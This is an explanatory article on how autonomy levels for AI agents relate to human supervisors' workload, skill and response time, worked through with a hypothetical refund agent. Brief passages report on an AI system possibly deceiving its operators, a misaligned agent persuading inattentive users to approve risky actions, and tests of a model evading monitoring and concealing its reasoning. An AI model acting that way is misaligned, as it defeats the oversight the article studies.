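# Do autonomy levels for AI agents reflect what human supervisors must do?

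## What does supervising an AI agent demand of a person?

Autonomy levels are numbered categories that sort automated systems by how independently they act. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) created an early and influential set in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The car industry later adopted its own levels for driving automation. Researchers have since proposed many more for artificial intelligence, including AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Organisations use such levels to decide how tightly to control a system. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, calls for more rigorous governance of agents with higher autonomy. Much of that control depends on a person who watches the system and steps in when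 it errs, so it matters whether a level also indicates what that person has to do.

### Agents, users and supervisors

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote two that emphasise different properties. OpenAI's refers to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes language models that direct their own steps and use of tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, find that several definitions describe an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. Differences between definitions affect what people expect to have to do themselves. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

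Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and the user may be another AI system. A supervisor is a person responsible for noticing when the agent goes wrong and for stopping or correcting it. A programmer who sets a coding agent to work and then checks its code is both user and supervisor. A customer who asks a shop's agent for a refund is only a user, and somebody at the shop has to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list the many tasks of a person who holds both roles: pursuing their own goal, granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences. The software developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began supervising before the agent ran, by configuring it to guard against mistakes they expected and revising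 its plans. They then monitored the run and reviewed the result.

An autonomy taxonomy sorts systems into categories, usually numbered levels, by how independently they act. Independence differs from capability, which is how well a system performs tasks. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision developers make about how much an agent operates without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work.

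A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent checks each request against the order record and the refund policy, then approves or refuses it. It decides 100 requests a day and gets four wrong, and nothing in its output shows which four. Its capability on this task is 96 correct decisions in 100. The retailer decides how much autonomy to give it, but the agent would make the same four mistakes whether a clerk confirmed every decision or it paid customers on its own.

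### Attention, skill and response time

Supervisory demand is what a person must supply for supervision to work: attention, skill and a timely response. When agents work continuously, attention runs short first. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at scale as a problem of allocating attention, since one person can follow only a limited amount of agent behaviour and must choose which agents to scrutinise. If the refund agent's supervisor checks ten of the day's hundred decisions at random, she has only about a 35 per cent chance of seeing any of the four errors. To be sure of seeing all four, she must read all hundred, which takes five hours at three minutes each.

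Reading them helps only if she can tell a wrong refund from a right one. She needs to know the policy, the exceptions staff make in practice, the usual forms of fraud and how to undo a bad decision. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that each approval of an agent's action requires an assessment by someone who is expert in the task and keeps track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. They argue that existing accounts of how the user's role changes at higher autonomy leave out these mental demands.

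A supervisor must respond within the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of an error and the point at which its harm can no longer be prevented. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) expect this time to shrink in military command as agents delegate to other agents, because failures then reach the commanders' picture of events sooner. They conclude that having an operator present does not prove that there is oversight.

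Supervisors need more attention and more skill to catch errors that nothing flags. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the fault when they had it. Refund decisions are easier to read than code, so supervisors may not miss errors at the same rate. But the refund agent's four errors also trigger no warning, so a supervisor who waits for one will miss them all.

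### Four ways in which supervision strains people

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, define workload as the mental effort a task requires relative to what the person can give. They usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low workload does not guarantee good supervision. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), an article on automated cars, describes long lulls while the automation can handle the driving and sudden spikes in workload when it cannot. A single rating at the end of a shift can average out the lulls and spikes, making the workload look comfortable.

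People lose situation awareness during the lulls, which means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it is likely to do next. The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the person about the situation. For the refund agent, they might ask how many refunds it has approved in the past hour, why the number has risen and what will happen if it keeps rising.

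People become less likely to detect rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Experimenters measure it by inserting known signals into a long watch and comparing detection rates across successive periods. Automation bias can affect even an alert person. Canellas and Haga describe it as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to look for it, once an automated judgement seems correct. Researchers measure it by planting wrong recommendations and counting how often people follow them. The refund supervisor sees 24 sound decisions for every faulty one, and so has good reason to expect the next to be sound.

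### Where the levels came from

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles, their mechanical arms and their sensors. It considers supervisory control, in which a computer runs parts of a task by itself while a person instructs it, monitors it and intervenes. Its ten-level scale describes ways to divide a task between the person and the computer.

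| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implements what the person has decided | Does the whole job up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to determine the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps to determine the options and suggests one | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carries it out or does not |
| 5 | Selects an action and implements it on approval | Approves or refuses |
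| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time to stop it | Stops it or lets it go ahead |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Asks for a report or does not |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report | Receives a report if one comes |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Receives a report if one comes |

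Up to level 4 of the scale, nothing happens unless the person acts. At level 5 the system acts once the person consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all. These differences in permission and information matter to a supervisor, but the scale doesn't measure how hard a decision is to judge or how often decisions arrive.

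A single number also doesn't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Automation can be high at one stage and low at another. One version of the refund agent might fetch the order record and compare it with the policy, then leave the decision to a clerk. Another might also make the decision and pay the refund. The two versions leave people with different work, which fits the paper's premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Later experiments on the degree of automation, which ranks systems by how much of a task they take over, rely on these stages.

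Most later ladders descend from these two works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the line from undersea teleoperation through the four-stage model to J3016, the driving standard of the engineering body SAE International, and then to "Levels of AGI", a ranking of progress towards artificial general intelligence. Regulators and designers have used levels in ways that go beyond what Sheridan intended. According to Canellas and Haga, he wrote in 2018 that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and he cited the American categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context.

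### The tasks that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automating more of a job does not simply shrink the person's share of it. The paper is about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and for which they may have provided little support. These tasks are of two kinds, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly under these conditions.

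Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and someone must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check it. When the computer processes more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

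Taking over an automated process requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must deal with a process that is already behaving strangely. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

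Not all of this applies to office software. Mackworth's watchers missed more signals after the first half hour but still detected some, so "impossible" is too strong even for the control room. A refund supervisor who opens cases one at a time is not waiting for a rare signal, and automation bias is the likelier danger for her. The argument about takeover applies more directly, since a clerk who has not decided a refund in a year will probably be slower to see what is wrong with one. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and argue that prolonged use weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They rely on research into earlier automation and on early findings about generative AI, so the claim is still partly an extrapolation for agents.

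### One agent, two jobs

Suppose the retailer's payment system sends the money as soon as the refund agent approves a request. The supervisor cannot prevent a wrong payment, because she sees it only after the money has gone. But she can notice a pattern, such as a run of refunds for goods that nobody returned, suspend the agent before it pays out more, and try to get the money back. To do this, she must watch the agent for as long as it is running, recognize trends, and have the authority to shut it off at once.

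Now suppose that the payment system holds every approved refund for a day. The supervisor can choose her hour, open the queue and read the cases. She may well spend longer on the work than before, and she needs to know the policy in detail, but she is in no hurry. Stopping a wrong payment on the following morning is as good as stopping it within a minute. (Wrong refusals change less: in both arrangements the retailer can reverse them later, at the price of an annoyed customer.)

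The agent has the same model, tools, instructions and error rate in both cases. Only a setting in the payment system differs, so a taxonomy that classifies the agent by its capability will assign both arrangements the same level. Sheridan and Verplank's scale separates them, with the one-day hold at level 6 and immediate payment with a report at level 7. But a one-hour hold also belongs at level 6, because an hour is plenty of time to stop a single refund. With that hold, someone would have to check the queue every hour that the agent runs, including at night, instead of once a day. How useful levels are for planning oversight depends on how often systems at the same level need different amounts of attention, skill and speed from their supervisors.

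## Do levels based on capability say what the supervisor must do?

The retailer's payment hold changed the supervisor's job without changing the refund agent. A capability level describes only the agent, so it would not reflect that change. Most such levels come from the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Capability levels would help people plan supervision if the demands on the supervisor rose or fell predictably with capability.

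### Levels of AGI

Later frameworks build on a ranking from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a series of levels instead of a single endpoint. Their "Levels of AGI" cover performance, which is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in it.

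| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People working through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | Early versions of ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
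| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version and is called "Exceptional" in the latest one, from September 2025, though the old name still appears in some later papers. The ratings of general systems still date from 2023 and do not describe current models.

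A general system earns a level only if it reaches that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but performed most other tasks at the Emerging level, so they counted as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish this mix of levels for each model. They did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks one should include and what share of them a system must pass.

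The ratings measure potential, whereas a supervisor deals with the agent as the organisation has deployed it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert, for example, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A percentile also compares the agent with people without counting its mistakes. The refund agent, which gets 96 decisions in 100 right, reaches the Competent threshold for this task if the median clerk gets 95 right, but not if the clerk gets 98. Its supervisor has four errors a day to find in either case.

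### A separate scale from tool to agent

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale from capability. For each level of autonomy, they suggest the capability that would probably make it workable and the risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to unlock it | Examples of risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None | None beyond existing ones |
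| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as human; rapid social change |
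| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; society-wide ennui; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment (pursuing goals that people did not intend); concentration of power |

The two scales are linked because some ways of working are impractical until a system is good enough. Morris and colleagues use "unlock" to mean that a capability makes people able or likely to deploy and adopt a way of working successfully. Narrow systems generally need higher performance than general ones to unlock the same level of autonomy, because a general system may be much better at some tasks than its overall level suggests. The three highest levels of autonomy may also require particular abilities, such as recognising when to ask a person for help.

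Designers and users may, however, choose less autonomy than a system could support, for safety or other reasons. Morris and colleagues point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people will still have reasons to use a car with no automation, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test or driving in weather that stops the sensors from working. Feng and colleagues separate capability from autonomy more explicitly, with an example in which the user's role changes while the model, tools and environment stay the same.

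The autonomy scale describes who leads the work, and a supervisor can infer some of her duties from that. At level 2 a person has to invoke the AI, so somebody is present whenever it starts work. At level 4 a person provides guidance, but the definition doesn't specify how often, how quickly or with what expertise. The risks listed for levels 1 and 2 are more informative about her duties. A clerk who loses skill may no longer recognise a bad refund, and one who trusts the agent too much may approve it. The table lists each risk at the level where it first appears, so both presumably persist at higher levels, where the clerk has less control.

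At level 5, Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. The retailer can let its refund agent run unattended today, although the agent makes four errors a day without consulting anyone. It would then have the independence of level 5 without the assumed reliability. No level on the scale describes such an agent, which needs a supervisor more than most agents do.

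### Autonomy levels adapted from driving

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the car industry's categories to AI agents. Their scale has five levels of autonomy above a zero point. They call whoever directs the agent the principal, which is usually one or more people but sometimes another AI system.

| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
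|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs every action |
| A.1: Restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees the other tasks |
| A.2: Partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Provides input for critical decisions |
| A.4: High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Maintains oversight when those circumstances do not hold |
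| A.5: Full | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

The definition of A.2 comes closest to specifying what a supervisor must do. A principal who must be ready to take control at any time has to pay attention throughout and respond promptly. But the definition doesn't specify how quickly they must respond or what skill they need to take over. It also suits cars better than some of the systems at that level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 there, partly because its user has to start each task and verify the output. That user can take an hour to verify an answer, because it has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a driver has to take over while the car is moving.

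At A.3, somebody has to recognise which decisions are critical. If the agent identifies them, the supervisor can wait for its questions, but she will miss any critical decision that it treats as routine. If she identifies them herself, she has to follow all of the agent's work. The job can also vary greatly between systems at this level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools as A.3. AlphaGo's supervisors start and end games, deal with technical problems and make sure that play follows the tournament's protocol. Supervising Claude can involve checking long sequences of actions in a web browser.

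A.4 has a similar gap. The principal's oversight resumes when the agent leaves its permitted circumstances, so somebody must notice that it has left them. Suppose the retailer restricts the refund agent to ordinary returns, which the agent handles alone. The agent fits A.4 whether the payment system pays immediately or holds the money for a day.

The scale's definitions have the principal doing less as autonomy rises, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's governance advice recommends more oversight. They suggest that periodic review may be enough at A.1, whereas A.4 may call for continuous monitoring and a means of overriding the agent. The definitions and the advice are compatible if people give fewer instructions while automated systems do more of the monitoring. But a retailer that plans its staffing from the definition of A.4 will put a clerk on call, while one that follows the advice may have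 a clerk watch the agent all day.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate three properties besides autonomy, and these supply some of the missing information. "Efficacy" combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 for efficacy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 3, although they share an autonomy level. "Goal complexity" affects the skill a supervisor needs. A supervisor can check an agent with a simple goal by comparing its output with its instructions, but long-term plans and trade-offs between values are hard for people to evaluate directly. The fourth property, "generality", is the range of tasks an agent can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest that a refined measure of efficacy could include the speed and reversibility of an agent's actions. Efficacy would then come close to measuring the time budget, and it would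 distinguish a refund that the payment system holds from one that it pays at once.

In their survey of agent evaluation, Lassiter and Bent describe this autonomy scale as centred on the agent's task performance and group it with methods that rely on capability benchmarks. That is only partly fair, because although each definition starts from what the system can do, most also give the principal a role, which a benchmark of the agent's performance would not measure.

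### Autonomy as a task-complexity threshold

A more recent definition makes autonomy a measured quantity. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the highest task complexity that an agent can complete from start to finish at a chosen rate of success:

Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is a level of complexity, SR(k) is the share of tasks at that level that the agent completes successfully, and H is the success rate the user requires. To measure complexity, Wang and colleagues group an agent's clicks and other small actions into steps that each have a purpose, then count the most detailed steps in a task. They tested the count by having a language model compare tasks from adjacent levels. The model rated the task with the higher count as more complex in 82.6 per cent of comparisons.

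An agent might succeed on 95 per cent of two-step tasks, 85 per cent of four-step tasks and 70 per cent of six-step tasks. Its autonomy would then be 4 for a user who requires 80 per cent success and 2 for one who requires 90 per cent. Unlike the verbal scales, this measure makes the user's tolerance for failure explicit. But agents with very different error rates can pass the same threshold. If deciding a refund takes four steps, the retailer's agent passes at 80 per cent. An agent that got 20 decisions in 100 wrong would also pass, but its supervisor would have five times as many errors to find.

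The formula also assigns an agent the highest level that passes, even if the agent does poorly on simpler tasks. Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to retrieve information and coordinate with others, particularly in simpler tasks. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that the agent can safely do every task below its level unsupervised.

When a task is too complex for an agent, Wang and colleagues recommend dividing it into simpler ones, such as asking for one component of a learning algorithm at a time. This can raise the success rate of each assignment while adding to the supervisor's work. If a job has four parts and the agent succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time, every part passes an 80 per cent threshold, but the whole job succeeds only about 66 per cent of the time if failures are independent and nobody corrects them along the way. To do better, somebody has to check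 the parts before the agent builds on them.

Wang and colleagues hope that their measure will help users to calibrate oversight, and, citing Bainbridge, they accept that automation can increase the need for oversight. They chose to count steps because the time a person takes to complete a task depends partly on that person's ability. That is a good reason when comparing agents, but an organisation planning supervision also needs to know the supervisor's ability. The measure also depends on the benchmarks available. In the 43 that Wang and colleagues examined, only 0.3 per cent of the examples involved legal work, so an autonomy level for a legal agent would rest on little evidence.

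### Other ladders towards AGI

OpenAI drew up a five-stage scale of AI capability in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions, innovators that aid invention, and organisations, meaning AI that can do an organisation's work. According to Quartz, the third stage meant AI that could act on a user's behalf for several days. Such an agent would keep working between its supervisor's shifts, but the stage doesn't specify whether an organisation should arrange handovers or leave the agent unsupervised at night.

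Newer schemes have more precise thresholds but still focus on the system. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for five levels, from fixed automation to full AGI. Fixed automation, at level 0, must score at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted workflows. A level 1 agent needs only 0.5 on bounded tasks, plus at least 60 per cent success with three or more tools when conditions change slightly. Replacing a script with an agent could therefore raise both the level and the number of failures. A level 2 system must improve itself for at least seven consecutive days and leave auditable changes. Reading those changes is extra work for a supervisor, whose knowledge of the agent's usual mistakes may soon be out of date.

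People also disagree about which label applies to current systems. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* divides AGI into competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent stages, and the research firm believes the first has arrived. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. A retailer that accepted either view would still not know how many refund decisions to check.

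### What happens when the refund agent improves?

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent a better model, which gets one decision in 250 wrong instead of one in 25. In a five-day week of 500 decisions, errors fall from 20 to two. Reading every case still takes the supervisor 25 hours, but she now finds an error every twelve and a half hours instead of every hour and a quarter. If she reads only ten cases a day, chosen at random, she will find an error about once every five weeks, compared with twice a week before. Either way, she gets much less practice in recognising the agent's mistakes.

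A lower error rate promised by the developer also takes longer to confirm. To be 95 per cent confident that errors are rarer than one in 25, the supervisor needs to read 74 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, which takes nearly four hours. For one in 250, she needs to read 748 cases and find no errors, which takes more than 37 hours. These figures assume that she recognises every error she reads.

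The improvement can still reduce how much supervision is worth paying for. If an average error costs the retailer $40, reading every case could save at most $800 a week with the old model and $80 with the new one. Twenty-five hours of a clerk's time would cost far more than $80, so the retailer could reasonably stop reading every case and concentrate on large refunds and unusual patterns. This argument holds only if errors are cheap and limited in size. If one wrong action could bankrupt the business or injure somebody, the supervisor has to guard against it however rarely it occurs.

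This arithmetic does not show that people overlook a larger share of errors when errors become rarer. Testing that would require experiments on human attention. The kind of error may also change. A better model will probably stop misreading dates and amounts before it learns to recognise a carefully forged receipt, which would leave the supervisor with fewer but harder cases. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers likewise tended to miss the less visible defects.

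Morris and colleagues expect the kind of risk to change as capability grows. They think Expert AGI would probably reduce the risk of tasks being done incorrectly, while a system at the next level or above might deceive its operators. There is some evidence that capability can make monitoring harder. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had acknowledged GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called the decline serious, although the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. Those tests concern deliberate evasion, so they provide little evidence about unintentional mistakes over refunds.

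Some improvements do make the supervisor's job easier, especially improvements in an agent's ability to recognise its own doubtful decisions. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a measure of this ability from Rabanser and colleagues, which is the probability that an agent expresses more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. With a perfect score, the original refund agent's four errors would be the four decisions in which it had least confidence. The supervisor could sort the day's cases by confidence and reach all four within twelve minutes. With a score of one half, the agent would still be 96 per cent accurate, but the ranking would be no better than chance and she would have to read all hundred cases.

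### What capability levels still offer a supervisor

Most of these frameworks were designed for other purposes, so it would be unfair to fault them for not planning supervisors' work. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. OpenAI devised its stages to track its own progress and planned to share them with investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024). A government that wants to know when AI might replace many workers needs to compare AI with people, and how long a clerk spends on each refund is irrelevant to that comparison. The objection is stronger against an organisation that reduces supervision solely because of a system's capability level.

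A task-by-task capability profile can still help the organisation decide which tasks need the most supervision. If an agent handles standard returns at the Expert level and suspected fraud at the Emerging level, its supervisor should spend more time on the fraud cases. The profile can also show where a supervisor may need help. An agent at the Expert level performs a task at least as well as 90 per cent of the adults who have the skill, so a supervisor of average ability might not be able to judge its work by comparing it with her own answer. She may still be able to check it against a receipt or a delivery record, which takes less expertise than making the decision herself.

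## Do levels based on the human's role say more?

Capability levels describe the agent, so the supervisor has to work out her own role. Some newer schemes instead classify an agent by what a person does while it works. Under these schemes, the retailer's refund agent can change level when the clerk's role changes, even if the model stays the same.

### Five roles, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role and list controls that the user must have at each level.

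| Level and role | Division of work | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand | Management of the plan; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2: Collaborator | User and agent plan together, divide the tasks and work in parallel | A way to hand control over in either direction; a shared view of progress |
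| 3: Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval |
| 4: Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for a risky step | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can set |
| 5: Observer | The agent plans and does everything, and the user can read its activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

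Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator finds sources and chooses the data herself, and asks the agent for summaries or snippets of code. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause it to request changes, but may be unable to take over the work. An approver supplies a password or confirms the report's format, and an observer receives the finished report. Only the user's role changes, which supports their claim that autonomy is a design decision. But the example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that the report would be equally good at all five levels.

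They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy compared with one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many minor decisions, where an occasional mistake does little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions they suggest are work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse, and closed environments where the agent cannot affect the outside world.

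### What the roles leave open

The refund agent's user is the customer, not the clerk who supervises it. Taken literally, Feng and colleagues' scheme therefore makes the customer the observer and gives the clerk no role. The retailer can avoid this by treating the clerk as the user, but it must then decide for itself which of its staff the level describes.

A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. In Feng and colleagues' example, she does so if she sees the agent repeating a search endlessly or inventing references. But she is working in parallel on the hypotheses and the data, so she will notice invented references only if she stops her own work to check. The collaborator level doesn't specify how often she should check.

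A consultant relies on the agent to ask good questions at the right time. Feng and colleagues don't settle how an agent should decide when to ask, and they expect it may need a training period with each user. A refund agent that asks the clerk about the tone of its emails, but never about a doubtful receipt, does little to help her supervise it.

Approvers of level 4 agents can have very different workloads, and the difference can come from a single setting, because the user chooses the conditions for approval. If the retailer requires approval only for refunds above $1,000, its clerk might get two requests a day and have hours to investigate each one. If a larger retailer requires approval for refunds above $20, its clerk might get two hundred requests in an eight-hour day. She would then have 2.4 minutes for each, less than the three minutes she needs just to read a case.

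Feng and colleagues list open questions for level 4, including how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" and how to stop a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also ask how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They have no data on how often users approve actions without looking, and only studies of people working with agents can provide it.

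An observer has less to do but a harder decision to make. She cannot correct individual refunds, because her only control shuts down the whole agent, which leaves every honest customer waiting. The refund agent normally makes about four errors a day, so finding one is no reason to switch it off. Even eight might not be enough, because if errors occur independently at a rate of 4 per cent, eight or more will occur by chance on about one day in twenty. Working only from the logs, she needs to know the usual error rate, recognise an unusual pattern and weigh it against the disruption of a shutdown. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring tools she should have and what should happen after she uses the switch.

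The user may also be another AI system. In one of their examples, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes it to a specialised medical agent and so becomes that agent's user. If the medical agent operates at level 4, the chatbot can give the approvals. The retailer could have a customer-service agent approve the refund agent's decisions, and the refund agent would still be at level 4 even though no person had approved them.

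### The OECD's four grades

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a simpler scheme that refers to a human throughout. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) has four grades of "action autonomy", adapted from aviation:

- **None:** the system cannot act on its output, which a person uses or disregards at will.
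- **Low:** the system acts if a person agrees.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person vetoes the action.
- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

The last three grades correspond to the common phrases "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) keeps the four grades for AI agents, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land.

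Like Sheridan and Verplank's longer scale, the grades separate the retailer's two payment settings, with the one-day hold rated as medium autonomy and immediate payment as high. They also share that scale's weakness of not separating a one-day hold from a one-hour hold, which is medium too.

People also find it hard to agree on a grade. In 2021 the OECD tested a draft of its framework in a survey, and 151 people fully classified one of seven AI systems. On average, only 56 per cent of answers agreed on a system's level of autonomy, which had three options, and 58 per cent agreed on the degree of human involvement. Among the criteria with published figures, only the appropriateness and quality of the data produced less agreement than autonomy. Respondents largely agreed about AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, but not about a credit-scoring system. They may have pictured different banks, since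 one might let staff overrule a score while another refuses loans automatically. The OECD concluded that its framework suits specific applications better than generic systems, and that classifying a system requires knowing the context of use.

### Certificates and code inspection

If a level depends on how an organisation has set up its agent, somebody has to check the set-up. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that specify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. To obtain one, a developer would give a third party, such as a government agency or non-profit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". The autonomy case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The third party would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The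 developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

A level 4 certificate for the refund agent would be useful to the clerk supervising it, because she could expect the agent to keep asking before it took consequential actions. But the certificate would limit only the agent's independence and would not require the clerk to examine what she approved. Feng and colleagues make a related point about AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a sign of danger. Such a framework may rate a level 5 agent that can earn money alone as less safe than a level 4 agent that cannot. They argue that the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to succeed.

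One way to assess an agent's autonomy is to read the code that runs it, which is cheaper than running the agent and avoids the risk that it does harm during the test. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. They scored two attributes of an agent's possible impact, its actions and its environment, and three attributes of how it is overseen.

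| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
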